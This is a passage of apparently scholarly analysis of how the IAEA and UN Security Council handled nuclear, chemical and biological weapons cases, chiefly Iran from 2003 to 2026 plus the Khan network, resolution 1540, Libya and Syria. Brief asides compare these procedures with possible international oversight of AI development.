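By November 2003 the Board of Governors knew that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement for many years. It "strongly deplored" the breaches but did not use the word "non-compliance", which would have led to a referral to the Security Council. The United States wanted a referral, but Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol, and they feared that a referral would undo both. For nearly two years they used the prospect of a referral to keep Iran negotiating.

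The arrangement failed in August 2005, when Iran rejected a European offer and resumed converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. The Europeans drafted a Board resolution that would have reported Iran to the Security Council at once. Russia and China objected, and many developing countries worried about a precedent that might restrict their own nuclear industries. On 24 September the Board instead found Iran in non-compliance but left "the timing and content of the report" for later. The vote was 22 to 1, with Venezuela against and 12 abstentions, including Russia and China. India, which was negotiating a nuclear trade deal with the United States, voted in favour once the sponsors had dropped the immediate report.

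Iran called the finding political, and the timing gave that claim some support. The breaches had been public since 2003, and Iran had corrected many of them. The conversion work that prompted the vote was under IAEA seals and cameras and broke no safeguards rule. The sponsors replied that the Statute sets no time limit for such a finding and that a country with a long record of concealment had to do more to restore confidence.

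Russia used the delay to offer to enrich uranium for Iran on Russian soil. On 10 January 2006 Iran instead broke the seals at Natanz to resume centrifuge research. At the end of that month the foreign ministers of the five permanent members and Germany met in London. Russia and China agreed to support reporting Iran to the Council, and the others agreed that the Council would take no action until the Board had met again in March. Egypt wanted the Board's resolution to mention a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, an indirect reference to Israel, and the United States reluctantly agreed.

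On 4 February 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against. The report came 133 days after the finding, and the wait had turned Russia's and China's abstentions into votes in favour. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol that month in response (IAEA, 2025), and inspectors lost access to the workshops where it made centrifuges.

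### From a statement to sanctions

The Council's first step was mild. In a statement approved by all fifteen members and read by its president on 29 March 2006, it called on Iran to suspend enrichment and asked the IAEA to report in thirty days. In April, Iran announced that it had enriched uranium for the first time at Natanz.

Resolution 1696, adopted on 31 July 2006, made suspension of enrichment compulsory under Article 40 and gave Iran until 31 August to comply. Qatar cast the only vote against. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid enrichment, so Iran had been able to say that it was exercising a right, but continuing to enrich now meant defying the Council.

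The Council unanimously adopted the first sanctions, resolution 1737, on 23 December 2006. The resolution barred countries from supplying Iran with materials and technology for enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water and missiles, froze the assets of named people and organisations, and created a committee to oversee the sanctions. Russia obtained an exemption for the power reactor it was building at Bushehr, and the Council replaced a proposed compulsory travel ban with a request that countries be vigilant about letting the named people enter or pass through.

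These sanctions came about four years and four months after the exiles' press conference, and about ten and a half months after the Board's report. Most of that time passed in Vienna, before the Council had the case. A large AI training run takes months, so a process this slow would probably end long after the model had been trained.

The Council adopted four more resolutions by 2010:

- **1747**, in March 2007, banned Iran from exporting arms.
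- **1803**, in March 2008, added travel bans and asked states to inspect suspicious cargo. Indonesia abstained.
- **1835**, in September 2008, repeated the earlier demands without new sanctions, because Russia would not accept any.
- **1929**, on 9 June 2010, banned most sales of heavy weapons to Iran, forbade it to work on ballistic missiles capable of carrying nuclear weapons, and set up a panel of experts.

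Resolution 1929 followed the exposure in September 2009 of a second enrichment plant, which Iran had built inside a mountain at Fordow. In May 2010 Brazil and Turkey persuaded Iran to agree to send some of its enriched uranium abroad in exchange for reactor fuel. The permanent members thought the offer left Iran with too much uranium and went ahead with sanctions. Brazil and Turkey voted against the resolution, and Lebanon abstained.

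Iran never obeyed the order to suspend. By 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges.

### The 2015 deal and the snapback clause

Iran and six powers (the five permanent members and Germany) concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on 14 July 2015. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, and to run about 5,000 centrifuges at Natanz for ten years. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again. In return, the powers would lift most nuclear sanctions. After years of ordering Iran to stop enriching, the Council now accepted enrichment within limits.

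The deal set a deadline for disputes over access, which the IAEA's ordinary agreements lack. If inspectors and Iran could not agree on terms for visiting a suspicious site within 14 days, a commission of the eight parties (the seven states and the European Union) had seven days to decide. Iran then had three days to comply. Five votes were enough for a decision, so the five Western members could outvote Iran, Russia and China. Critics complained that 24 days would let Iran clean up a site, but uranium particles are hard to remove completely, as inspections at Kalaye had shown.

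On 20 July 2015 the Council unanimously endorsed the deal in resolution 2231. The old sanctions ended on 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps. The Western governments feared that if Iran cheated later, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. The resolution therefore contained a procedure that diplomats call "snapback":

1. A state that belonged to the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance" of the commitments. It was supposed to try the deal's own dispute procedure first, but it did not need a finding by the IAEA.
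2. The Council then had thirty days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the president had to.
3. If the Council adopted that resolution, nothing changed.
4. If it did not, all the earlier resolutions applied again when the thirty days ran out.

A veto normally protects the accused state by blocking sanctions. Here the vote was on continuing sanctions relief, so France, the United Kingdom or the United States could restore the sanctions by voting against it, and Russia and China had no sanctions resolution to veto. Iran's supporters also needed nine votes to continue the relief, whereas normally the states seeking sanctions need nine votes.

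Russia and China probably accepted the clause because it could restore only measures they had already voted for, and because it would expire. Paragraph 8 of the resolution, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), set all the resolution's provisions to end ten years after the deal's Adoption Day, on 18 October 2025. Iran warned that it would treat a return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying with the deal, so using the clause could end the deal it was meant to protect.

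The first attempt to use resolution 2231's snapback clause failed. President Donald Trump had taken the United States out of the nuclear deal in May 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. In August 2020 his government notified the Council to trigger the clause anyway, arguing that the resolution still named the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen members rejected the claim, and the Council's president declined to act on it. The United States announced that the sanctions were back, but almost no other government applied them. The clause was written to restore sanctions automatically, but it worked only if other governments accepted that it had been triggered properly.

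Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. In February 2021 it again stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and two months later it began enriching uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% needed for a bomb.

### The finding of June 2025 and the strikes

The second finding of non-compliance began with an archive of Iran's old weapons research, which Israeli agents stole from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. That September, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the General Assembly that Iran had hidden nuclear material at Turquzabad, near Tehran. Inspectors took samples there in 2019 and found uranium particles that Iran never credibly explained. Checks on the ground thus supported the Israeli tip, unlike the claims of Colin Powell's sources about Iraq in 2003.

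The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a resolution its Board adopted on 12 June 2025, names three undeclared locations that were part of a "structured programme" Iran had pursued until the early 2000s. It records that Iran kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, then moved it to an unknown location. It also accuses Iran of "sanitizing" sites and giving inaccurate explanations.

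The Board found Iran in non-compliance on these grounds, and separately found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. The legal case was mostly about Iran's past activities and its refusal to explain them. The greater danger was Iran's growing stock of uranium enriched to 60%. Iran had declared that stock to the agency, so holding it did not in itself breach safeguards, and the resolution mentions it only as a concern.

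The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions. SpaceWar's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) lists China, Russia and Burkina Faso as the opponents. The Board again postponed reporting Iran to the Council, in almost the same words as in 2005, and expressed support for the talks then under way between the United States and Iran. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at Fordow, according to DW.

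Israel attacked Iran the next day, 13 June. Its strikes continued until 24 June and hit several nuclear facilities, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Neither government had asked the Council for authority. Israel said it was acting to prevent an imminent threat. The Council had unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's reactor, but it adopted no resolution on the strikes of June 2025.

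The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

### Snapback in September 2025

Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August 2025, when the clause was about to expire. They offered to postpone the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, and the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting the bombed sites, but the three governments did not think this was enough.

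On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. According to United Nations records, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against and two abstained. The resolution would have failed even without a veto, because it was five votes short of passing. A week later, a Russian and Chinese draft to delay the sanctions by six months failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September, thirty days after the notification.

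Russia and China rejected the result. They argue that the three governments had no right to use the clause and that resolution 2231 has since expired. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said in Tehran Times' *End of the ‘unipolar order’* that the Council "has ended its consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue". The expiry argument is weak by itself, because paragraph 9 of the resolution cancels the expiry if the old sanctions have already returned. The dispute therefore depends on whether the three governments had the right to use the clause, and no court or other body has authority to settle that.

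Most of the Council considers the sanctions binding, but China and Russia consider them void. The clause allowed sanctions to be restored without a vote, but running them still required cooperation. By September 2026 the sanctions committee still had no chair and could not work, and China and Russia had rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). On 17 September 2026 the two countries vetoed an American draft to extend the panel for a year. Eleven members voted for it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. France's ambassador said his country would study how to enforce the sanctions. One possibility, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026), was a monitoring team like the one governments had set up for North Korea.

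### The war of 2026

After the strikes of June 2025, Iran let inspectors into undamaged facilities but not into the damaged ones. On 20 November 2025 the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium and its compliance with the revived Council resolutions. The vote was 19 to 3 with 12 abstentions, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025). Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

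American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi advising on verification. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped its inspections. Satellite images later showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy water plant. Iran fired on targets across the region.

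The Council responded in March by condemning Iran's attacks on its neighbours "in the strongest terms" and demanding that Iran stop interfering with shipping. The vote was 13 to none, with China and Russia abstaining (United Nations, *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2817 (2026) Condemning Iran’s ‘Egregious Attacks’ against Neighbours*, 2026). Nearly 140 states co-sponsored the text, and members rejected a competing Russian draft. The United States, whose strikes had helped to start the war, held the Council's presidency that month.

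In June Qatar and Pakistan brokered a pause, the terms of which appear in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an Iranian news site's Persian version of an IAEA report. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum under which a final agreement would settle what happened to the enriched uranium, partly by diluting it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum dead on 8 July. By early December strikes had become less frequent, but the two sides were still fighting for control of the Strait of Hormuz. Araghchi said Iran's proposal based on the memorandum still stood, and Qatari and Emirati officials met the American vice president on 3 December to try to revive talks, according to Infokava's *Iran in Doha* (2026).

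### The second report to the Council

The Board still had not reported its 2025 finding to the Security Council. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States acknowledged that the Statute required the report, and said the Board had put it off at successive meetings to give Iran time to change course. Iran had instead reduced its cooperation. On 9 September 2026, 454 days after the finding, the Board voted to report it.

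| Board vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, 24 September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | Abstained |
| Report, 4 February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | In favour |
| Finding, 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Against |
| Report, 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Against |

The delay won votes for the report in both 2006 and 2026, but Russia and China, which can veto Council resolutions, voted for it only in 2006. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation on conflict, called the new resolution "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would block any pressure on Iran.

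The report did have a legal use. The Council was already receiving Grossi's reports, but only under the revived resolutions that Russia and China consider void. A report under the IAEA Statute does not depend on snapback, so they could not dismiss it on that ground. Iran rejected it anyway, and its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, argued that the attacks had caused the conduct the Board was condemning, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The attacks cannot explain the original finding, which covered failures from 2019 onwards, but his argument has more force against the later complaints about access.

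Grossi briefed the Council on 27 October. Russia and China voted against holding the meeting but could not veto a procedural decision, and the agenda passed by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports no other vote. A majority could keep Iran on the Council's agenda but could not secure a substantive decision. An earlier meeting on Iran in 2026 had opened with the same division. United Nations' *Non-proliferation* shows that the division did not follow regional lines, since the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Liberia voted with the Western members.

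### What inspectors can see

In late 2026 inspectors could work at only one Iranian site, the Russian-built power station at Bushehr. They visited it in September and October, and Iran was helping them prepare to check the station's used fuel before a transfer planned for 2027. They had no access to the enrichment plants, or to the research reactor and laboratories in Tehran that the 2025 strikes had left untouched.

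Their main concern is the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% that the agency estimates Iran had when the attacks began. Enriched further, it would be enough for ten nuclear weapons by an IAEA measure, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site. Early in 2026 its analysts saw in satellite pictures that vehicles were regularly visiting the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the material, but they could not see what the vehicles were carrying.

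Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, just before the strikes of June 2025. Inspectors had arranged to visit it but had to cancel. They still do not know precisely where it is, as the four Western governments complained in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

Grossi told the Council that remote monitoring had found no sign that Iran was repairing or rebuilding the bombed facilities, but that "nothing replaces access" (Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*). In its November report, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, which reflects missing information and is not evidence of a bomb.

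Iran says that it cannot admit inspectors while the United States threatens further attacks. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). The fear of further attacks is reasonable, since the IAEA withdrew its own staff for safety in 2025 and bombing resumed eight months later. But it does not explain why Iran has withheld written accounts of its uranium, or why it did not take up the IAEA's offer to examine the new plant's design at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran.

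### Time for diplomacy, or a path to force

Supporters of reporting argue that it gave diplomats time. Their best evidence predates the Council's involvement. Iran suspended enrichment between 2003 and 2005, while a referral was only a threat, and resumed it when the threat was about to be carried out. From 2006 to 2013 the Council's orders did not stop Iran's centrifuges, though its sanctions made it harder for Iran to buy parts. These sanctions also helped bring about the 2015 deal, but much tougher American and European restrictions on Iran's oil sales and banks probably did more to persuade Iran to negotiate. Governments found those restrictions easier to justify because the Council had already condemned the programme.

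The 2015 nuclear deal was the largest result of reporting Iran to the Council. Iran sent about eleven tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and stayed within the deal's main limits for more than three years. The United States left the deal while Iran was still complying with those limits, and the Council could do nothing because resolution 2231 contained a procedure for punishing Iran but none for punishing a permanent member that withdrew.

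Critics can point out that the process ended in two wars that the Council never authorised. Iranian officials have accused the IAEA of giving Israel a pretext, since the bombing began a day after the Board's vote. But Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations for the attack in November 2024, seven months before the vote, so the vote cannot have been the cause. It may have made the attack easier to defend in public. Force had also accompanied diplomacy for years before the attack, including sabotage, the killing of Iranian scientists, and a computer worm that wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz around 2010.

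The United States and Iran were still negotiating when bombing began in June 2025 and again in February 2026. The first time, their negotiators were due to meet two days later, and the second time, they had met two days earlier. Nearly 23 years passed between the exposure of Natanz and the first open attack on it. Reporting deserves some credit for that interval, but it could not stop governments that preferred to strike from attacking during negotiations.

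The strikes did more damage to the enrichment plants than any resolution had, but they also ended inspectors' checks on Iran's 60% enriched uranium. Inspectors had measured 432.9 of the estimated 440.9 kilograms before June 2025 and have measured none since. An attack on a data centre could leave a similar doubt, because the attackers would not know whether someone had already copied the model elsewhere.

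## Private suppliers, Syria and biological weapons, 2004–2022

The centrifuges that inspectors saw at Natanz in 2003 followed a design that Iran had bought from a smuggling network led by Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who built up Pakistan's enrichment programme. The network had also supplied North Korea and Libya. IAEA referrals deal with governments that break their own commitments, so they were of little use against dealers working across several countries. In April 2004 the Security Council responded by ordering every state to control such dealers. Over the next eighteen years it received reports about a bombed reactor and poison gas in Syria, and a Russian complaint about laboratories in Ukraine. No other government endorsed the complaint's central charge.

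### The Khan network

In the 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to a European enrichment firm, and he took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. Pakistan bought parts for its programme through private dealers abroad, and Khan and some of these dealers later sold the same technology to other countries. According to *AQ Khan Redux*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, the business was new because customers could buy everything from enrichment equipment to weapon designs, and because the sellers combined a state programme's knowledge with private factories for profit.

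Libya began in 1997 with 20 assembled centrifuges and some components, according to Mishra (2006). For a much larger order, the network used a Malaysian factory, Scomi Precision Engineering, to machine the parts. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nonproliferation*, B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, controlled a trading company that received the parts from Malaysia and loaded them onto a German ship bound for Libya by way of Italy. On 4 October 2003, authorities in the Italian port of Taranto seized five containers from the ship. The wooden boxes inside carried the logo of the Malaysian factory, whose owners said they had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

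Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan questioned around twenty of his associates and prosecuted none of them. Authorities in eight other countries charged about fifteen people, and the sentences ranged from fines to seven years in prison. Investigators did not always share what they knew, possibly because some governments wanted to protect their intelligence sources. The IAEA could not refer Pakistan to the Council for breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty because Pakistan had never joined it.

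A hidden AI project could buy chips in much the same way, through a trading company in a third country and from suppliers who did not ask or did not know who the customer was.

### An order to every state: resolution 1540

President George W. Bush asked the General Assembly in September 2003 for a Council resolution that would make such dealings a crime everywhere. According to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, the United States circulated a draft in December among the permanent members, who debated it for months before the elected members or the public could join in. The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, twelve weeks after Khan's confession.

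As the London research institute Chatham House explains, the Council built on its 1992 declaration about the spread of these weapons to make binding rules under Chapter VII. UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004) orders every state to:

- give no support to private groups or individuals who try to obtain, make, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the missiles and other means of delivering them;
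- pass and enforce laws that forbid anyone to do these things, or to help or finance them;
- account for related materials and guard them, police its borders, and control exports, including goods that merely pass through its ports.

These duties also bind states that never signed a weapons treaty, and they have no end date. They concern any "non-State actor", which the resolution defines as a person or body "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Most leading AI projects belong to companies, so a similar resolution that made governments answer for private AI developers would suit the industry better than one modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But if the Council copied this definition, a company working under a government licence could argue that it had lawful authority and that the resolution did not cover it.

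Enforcement is weak. The Council "decides" that states must pass laws, but only "calls upon" them to report on what they have done. It set up a committee of all fifteen members to examine the reports, at first for two years, and has since extended the committee's mandate several times, now until November 2032. With help from a small group of experts, the committee can comment on reports, match states that need legal or technical help with states that offer it, and visit countries that invite it. It cannot inspect factories or punish states, and it relies heavily on what governments choose to write. More than 180 states have sent at least one report. The report by Kazakhstan (2019) opens with assurances that the country supports the resolution and is committed to disarmament.

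It is hard to say how much illegal trade the resolution has stopped, but it gave governments a reason to close gaps in their laws. Some were slow to do so. Malaysia, where the centrifuge parts came from, did not pass a comprehensive export control law until 2010.

#### Was the Council making law?

States normally take on general obligations by signing treaties. The Council's orders usually concern a particular conflict or country and lapse when the matter is settled, but resolution 1540 set permanent rules for all states. The main precedent was resolution 1373, adopted two weeks after the attacks of September 2001, which ordered all states to act against the financing of terrorism.

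India warned that the Council was taking on a legislative role that the Charter had not given it. Pakistan, which held an elected seat, said that fifteen states could not legislate for the world. It added that the five permanent members were poorly placed to enforce disarmament, since they had nuclear weapons and vetoes. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) describes how the text developed from an initiative against proliferation into a code of conduct that the permanent members could agree on.

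Supporters replied that terrorists might exploit the gap in the law before a treaty could close it, and that Article 25 already bound every member to carry out the Council's decisions. As concessions, the sponsors added a paragraph protecting existing treaties and the agencies that run them, and at China's request they removed a reference to intercepting ships. Pakistan eventually voted in favour.

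The resolution has operated despite the legal objection, but the fairness objection would arise again with AI. The two countries that dominate the industry could write rules for other countries' companies and veto any that hampered their own.

### Libya's confession

Libya began secret talks with British and American officials in March 2003 and let their experts visit its weapons sites after the seizure at Taranto. On 19 December it announced it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, told the Board in March 2004 that inspectors had unrestricted access to every location they had asked to see.

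Libya had broken its safeguards agreement, so the Board had to report it to the Council, but the Board did not want to punish a state for admitting a breach. The resolution it adopted on 10 March, quoted in the agency's letter to the Council (IAEA, 2004), found Libya in non-compliance, commended it for correcting this and asked ElBaradei to report the matter "for information purposes only". In April the Council's president read out a statement welcoming Libya's decision, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Welcomes Libya’s Decision to Abandon Weapons of Mass Destruction Programmes* (2004).

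The finding on Libya came 82 days after the announcement, far sooner than Iran's, mainly because nobody disputed the facts. A government that found and shut down a dangerous AI project on its own territory might be more willing to disclose it if a report could end this way. Later events made Libya's example less attractive. In March 2011 the Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya's civil war, and a NATO-led air campaign helped rebels overthrow the government that had disarmed. North Korea said the disarmament deal had been a trick to leave Libya defenceless.

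### Syria's reactor

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Israel had concluded that the building was a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help to make plutonium, but did not tell the IAEA before bombing it. The United States showed the agency its evidence in April 2008. ElBaradei criticised both governments, because inspectors could have checked the building if the agency had been told before the raid.

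By then Syria had levelled the site and put up a new structure. It allowed one inspection, in June 2008, and the team found particles of processed uranium. Syria then refused to let inspectors return. It maintained that the original building had been an ordinary military building.

According to Hibbs (2011), a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, the agency reached its judgement without access. The new Director General, Yukiya Amano, had his staff assess the American intelligence and then found public data that appeared to support it. In May 2011 he concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. He acknowledged that the agency lacked "absolute proof", according to Fox News, which also reported that no earlier recommendation for referral had depended on interpreting evidence in this way.

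The IAEA Board found Syria in non-compliance on 9 June 2011 and referred it to the Security Council by 17 votes to 6, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Divided IAEA sends Syria to UN Security Council*. Russia and China voted against. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* reports eleven abstentions, including Brazil, India and South Africa, which were then Council members. A diplomat from one of the abstaining countries called the legal basis "fragile".

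The Council discussed the referral behind closed doors in July 2011 and adopted nothing. Russia argued that a building destroyed in 2007 could not threaten the peace four years later. Syria's government had begun shooting protesters that spring. Russia was angry about how NATO was using the Council's resolution on Libya, and it did not want to give Western governments a second reason to act against its ally. Russia and China both opposed sanctions, so no member put them to a vote.

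The agency got its answers only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new authorities opened the sites, and in August 2026 inspectors watched workers dig up the remains of the reactor. The authorities also showed the inspectors an undeclared location holding 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them as fuel rods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past secret nuclear* (2026). Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, said the reactor had been nearly complete and could have made material for nuclear weapons, according to Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026).

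The IAEA Board closed Syria's case on 9 September 2026, fifteen years and three months after the referral and on the same day it reported Iran to the Council. The Straits Times' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* says that no state objected to closing the case.

Israel and the United States had been right about the building, and the IAEA had been right to rely on intelligence that it could partly check. But the raid destroyed only the reactor, and the fuel stayed in Syria, undeclared and not under IAEA seal, through thirteen years of civil war. The raid also removed the best chance of proving the case at the time, which made it easier for governments with doubts to abstain.

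### Poison gas and the Secretary-General's investigation

Reports of chemical weapons use in Syria reached the UN by another route, the Secretary-General's Mechanism. The General Assembly in 1987 and the Council in 1988 asked the Secretary-General to investigate any report by a member state that someone had used chemical or biological weapons. The mechanism has no permanent inspectors, so the UN keeps a list of experts and laboratories that governments offer. The Secretary-General can send a team without a Council vote, so no state can veto an investigation. But the team needs the host government's permission to enter, and the mechanism covers only the use of weapons, not secret work to develop them.

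The Syrian government was the first to request an investigation during the civil war, accusing rebels in March 2013 of using chemical weapons at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo. France and the United Kingdom asked the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, to also investigate other incidents in which they suspected the government. Syria objected, and the UN team, led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström, did not reach Damascus until 18 August.

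Three days later rockets carrying nerve agent hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs a short drive from the team's hotel, and killed hundreds of people. Syria agreed to let the inspectors go there. A sniper fired on their convoy on the first trip, but they collected blood, soil and rocket fragments and interviewed survivors. On 16 September Ban gave the Council the team's report, which found "clear and convincing evidence" of sarin. The team had no mandate to say who had fired the rockets, but it published the rockets' measurements and, for some, the direction of flight. Other analysts used these to argue that the rockets had come from government territory.

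The inspectors moved quickly in large part because they happened to be in the city already, having come to Syria for other incidents. The political response was also unusually fast. The United States threatened air strikes, and on 9 September Russia proposed that Syria hand over its chemical weapons instead. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans them. On 27 September, 37 days after the attack, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118.

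The resolution declared any use of chemical weapons a threat to international peace. It ordered Syria to admit inspectors to any site and to give up its stockpile on a timetable set by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention. If Syria disobeyed, the Council would "impose measures under Chapter VII". Russia accepted this wording because the measures would need a further resolution, which it could veto.

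Syria shipped out the last of its roughly 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals in June 2014, but the OPCW kept finding gaps in Syria's declaration. Nine years after the resolution, the Council was still receiving regular briefings on the subject, according to a digest from the Indian research institute IDSA (2022).

#### The investigators who could name names

From 2014 the OPCW confirmed new attacks, mostly with chlorine. Its fact-finding team, like Sellström's, could establish that someone had used a chemical but not who had used it. In August 2015 the Council created a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible. Russia supported it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*.

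The mechanism blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and for the sarin that killed dozens of people at Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. It also blamed the Islamic State group for two attacks with mustard agent. In February 2017 Britain, France and the United States had tried to use the early findings to carry out the threat in resolution 2118. Nine members voted for their draft resolution imposing sanctions, but Russia and China vetoed it.

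The mechanism's mandate was due to expire that November. Four attempts to renew it failed in just over three weeks:

| Date (2017) | Proposed by | Terms | For–against–abstaining | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | United States | One more year | 11–2–2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November | United States | One more year | 11–2–2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November | Bolivia | Renewal with changes Russia wanted | 4–7–4 | Too few votes |
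| 17 November | Japan | 30 days | 12–2–1 | Russian veto |

Russia cast the October veto two days before the mechanism reported on Khan Shaykhun, arguing that members should read the report before voting. UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons* describes the first vote of 16 November as the tenth time Russia had blocked Council action on Syria. Japan's draft, which would have extended the investigators' mandate by only a month, also failed, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism*.

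Russia complained that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on samples that others had collected. This was a real weakness, and the investigators acknowledged that the site had been too dangerous to visit. But they had also compared the sarin's impurities with chemicals from Syria's surrendered stockpile, and the two matched. Russia's behaviour suggests that method was not its main concern, since it had accepted investigators who could find only that a chemical had been used, but ended the work of those who could say that Syria, its ally, had used it.

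### The chemical convention's routes

The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own procedures for suspected breaches, with no veto in them. Under Article IX, any member state can ask another to clear up a doubt, and the OPCW's Executive Council can pass the question on and demand an answer within ten days. If that fails, or without trying it first, a member can demand a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory. The state being inspected has no right to refuse. The convention and its annex set the timetable:

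1. The accuser sends the OPCW the location and the reasons for its concern.
2. The Executive Council, which has 41 members, can stop the inspection within 12 hours, but only if three-quarters of its members judge the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accuser and the accused do not take part in that decision.
3. The Director-General warns the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors land.
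4. The state must take them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them inside within 108 hours.
5. They then have up to 84 hours to inspect. The state may cover sensitive equipment or papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, but must offer another way to settle the inspectors' doubts.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors could be inside a suspected site about five days after the warning, compared with 24 days under the access procedure in Iran's 2015 nuclear deal. But no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments seem to have feared that the inspectors would find nothing, that the request would reveal their intelligence, or that the accused state would demand an inspection in return. The challenge inspection clause may still deter cheating, but because it is untested, it is an uncertain model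 for an AI treaty.

Under Article XII, once a breach is established, the OPCW's Conference, where all members sit, can suspend a state's rights and recommend joint measures by members, such as stopping trade in certain chemicals. In cases of "particular gravity" it must bring the matter to the General Assembly and the Security Council. If the case is also urgent, the Executive Council can go to both bodies directly.

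After the Joint Investigative Mechanism closed, other governments turned to the OPCW, whose members voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let its staff identify attackers, over Russian objections. A new team there blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017, and in April 2021 members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation. The penalty was small, but it was the first the convention's members had imposed, and Russia could not prevent it.

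### Biological weapons without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and possession of biological weapons but created no inspectorate. Under Article V, members consult one another about problems. Under Article VI, any member that believes another has broken the convention may complain to the Security Council, enclosing "all possible evidence" and asking the Council to consider it. Members promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. Article VI does not specify how the Council should investigate, and a permanent member can veto an investigation.

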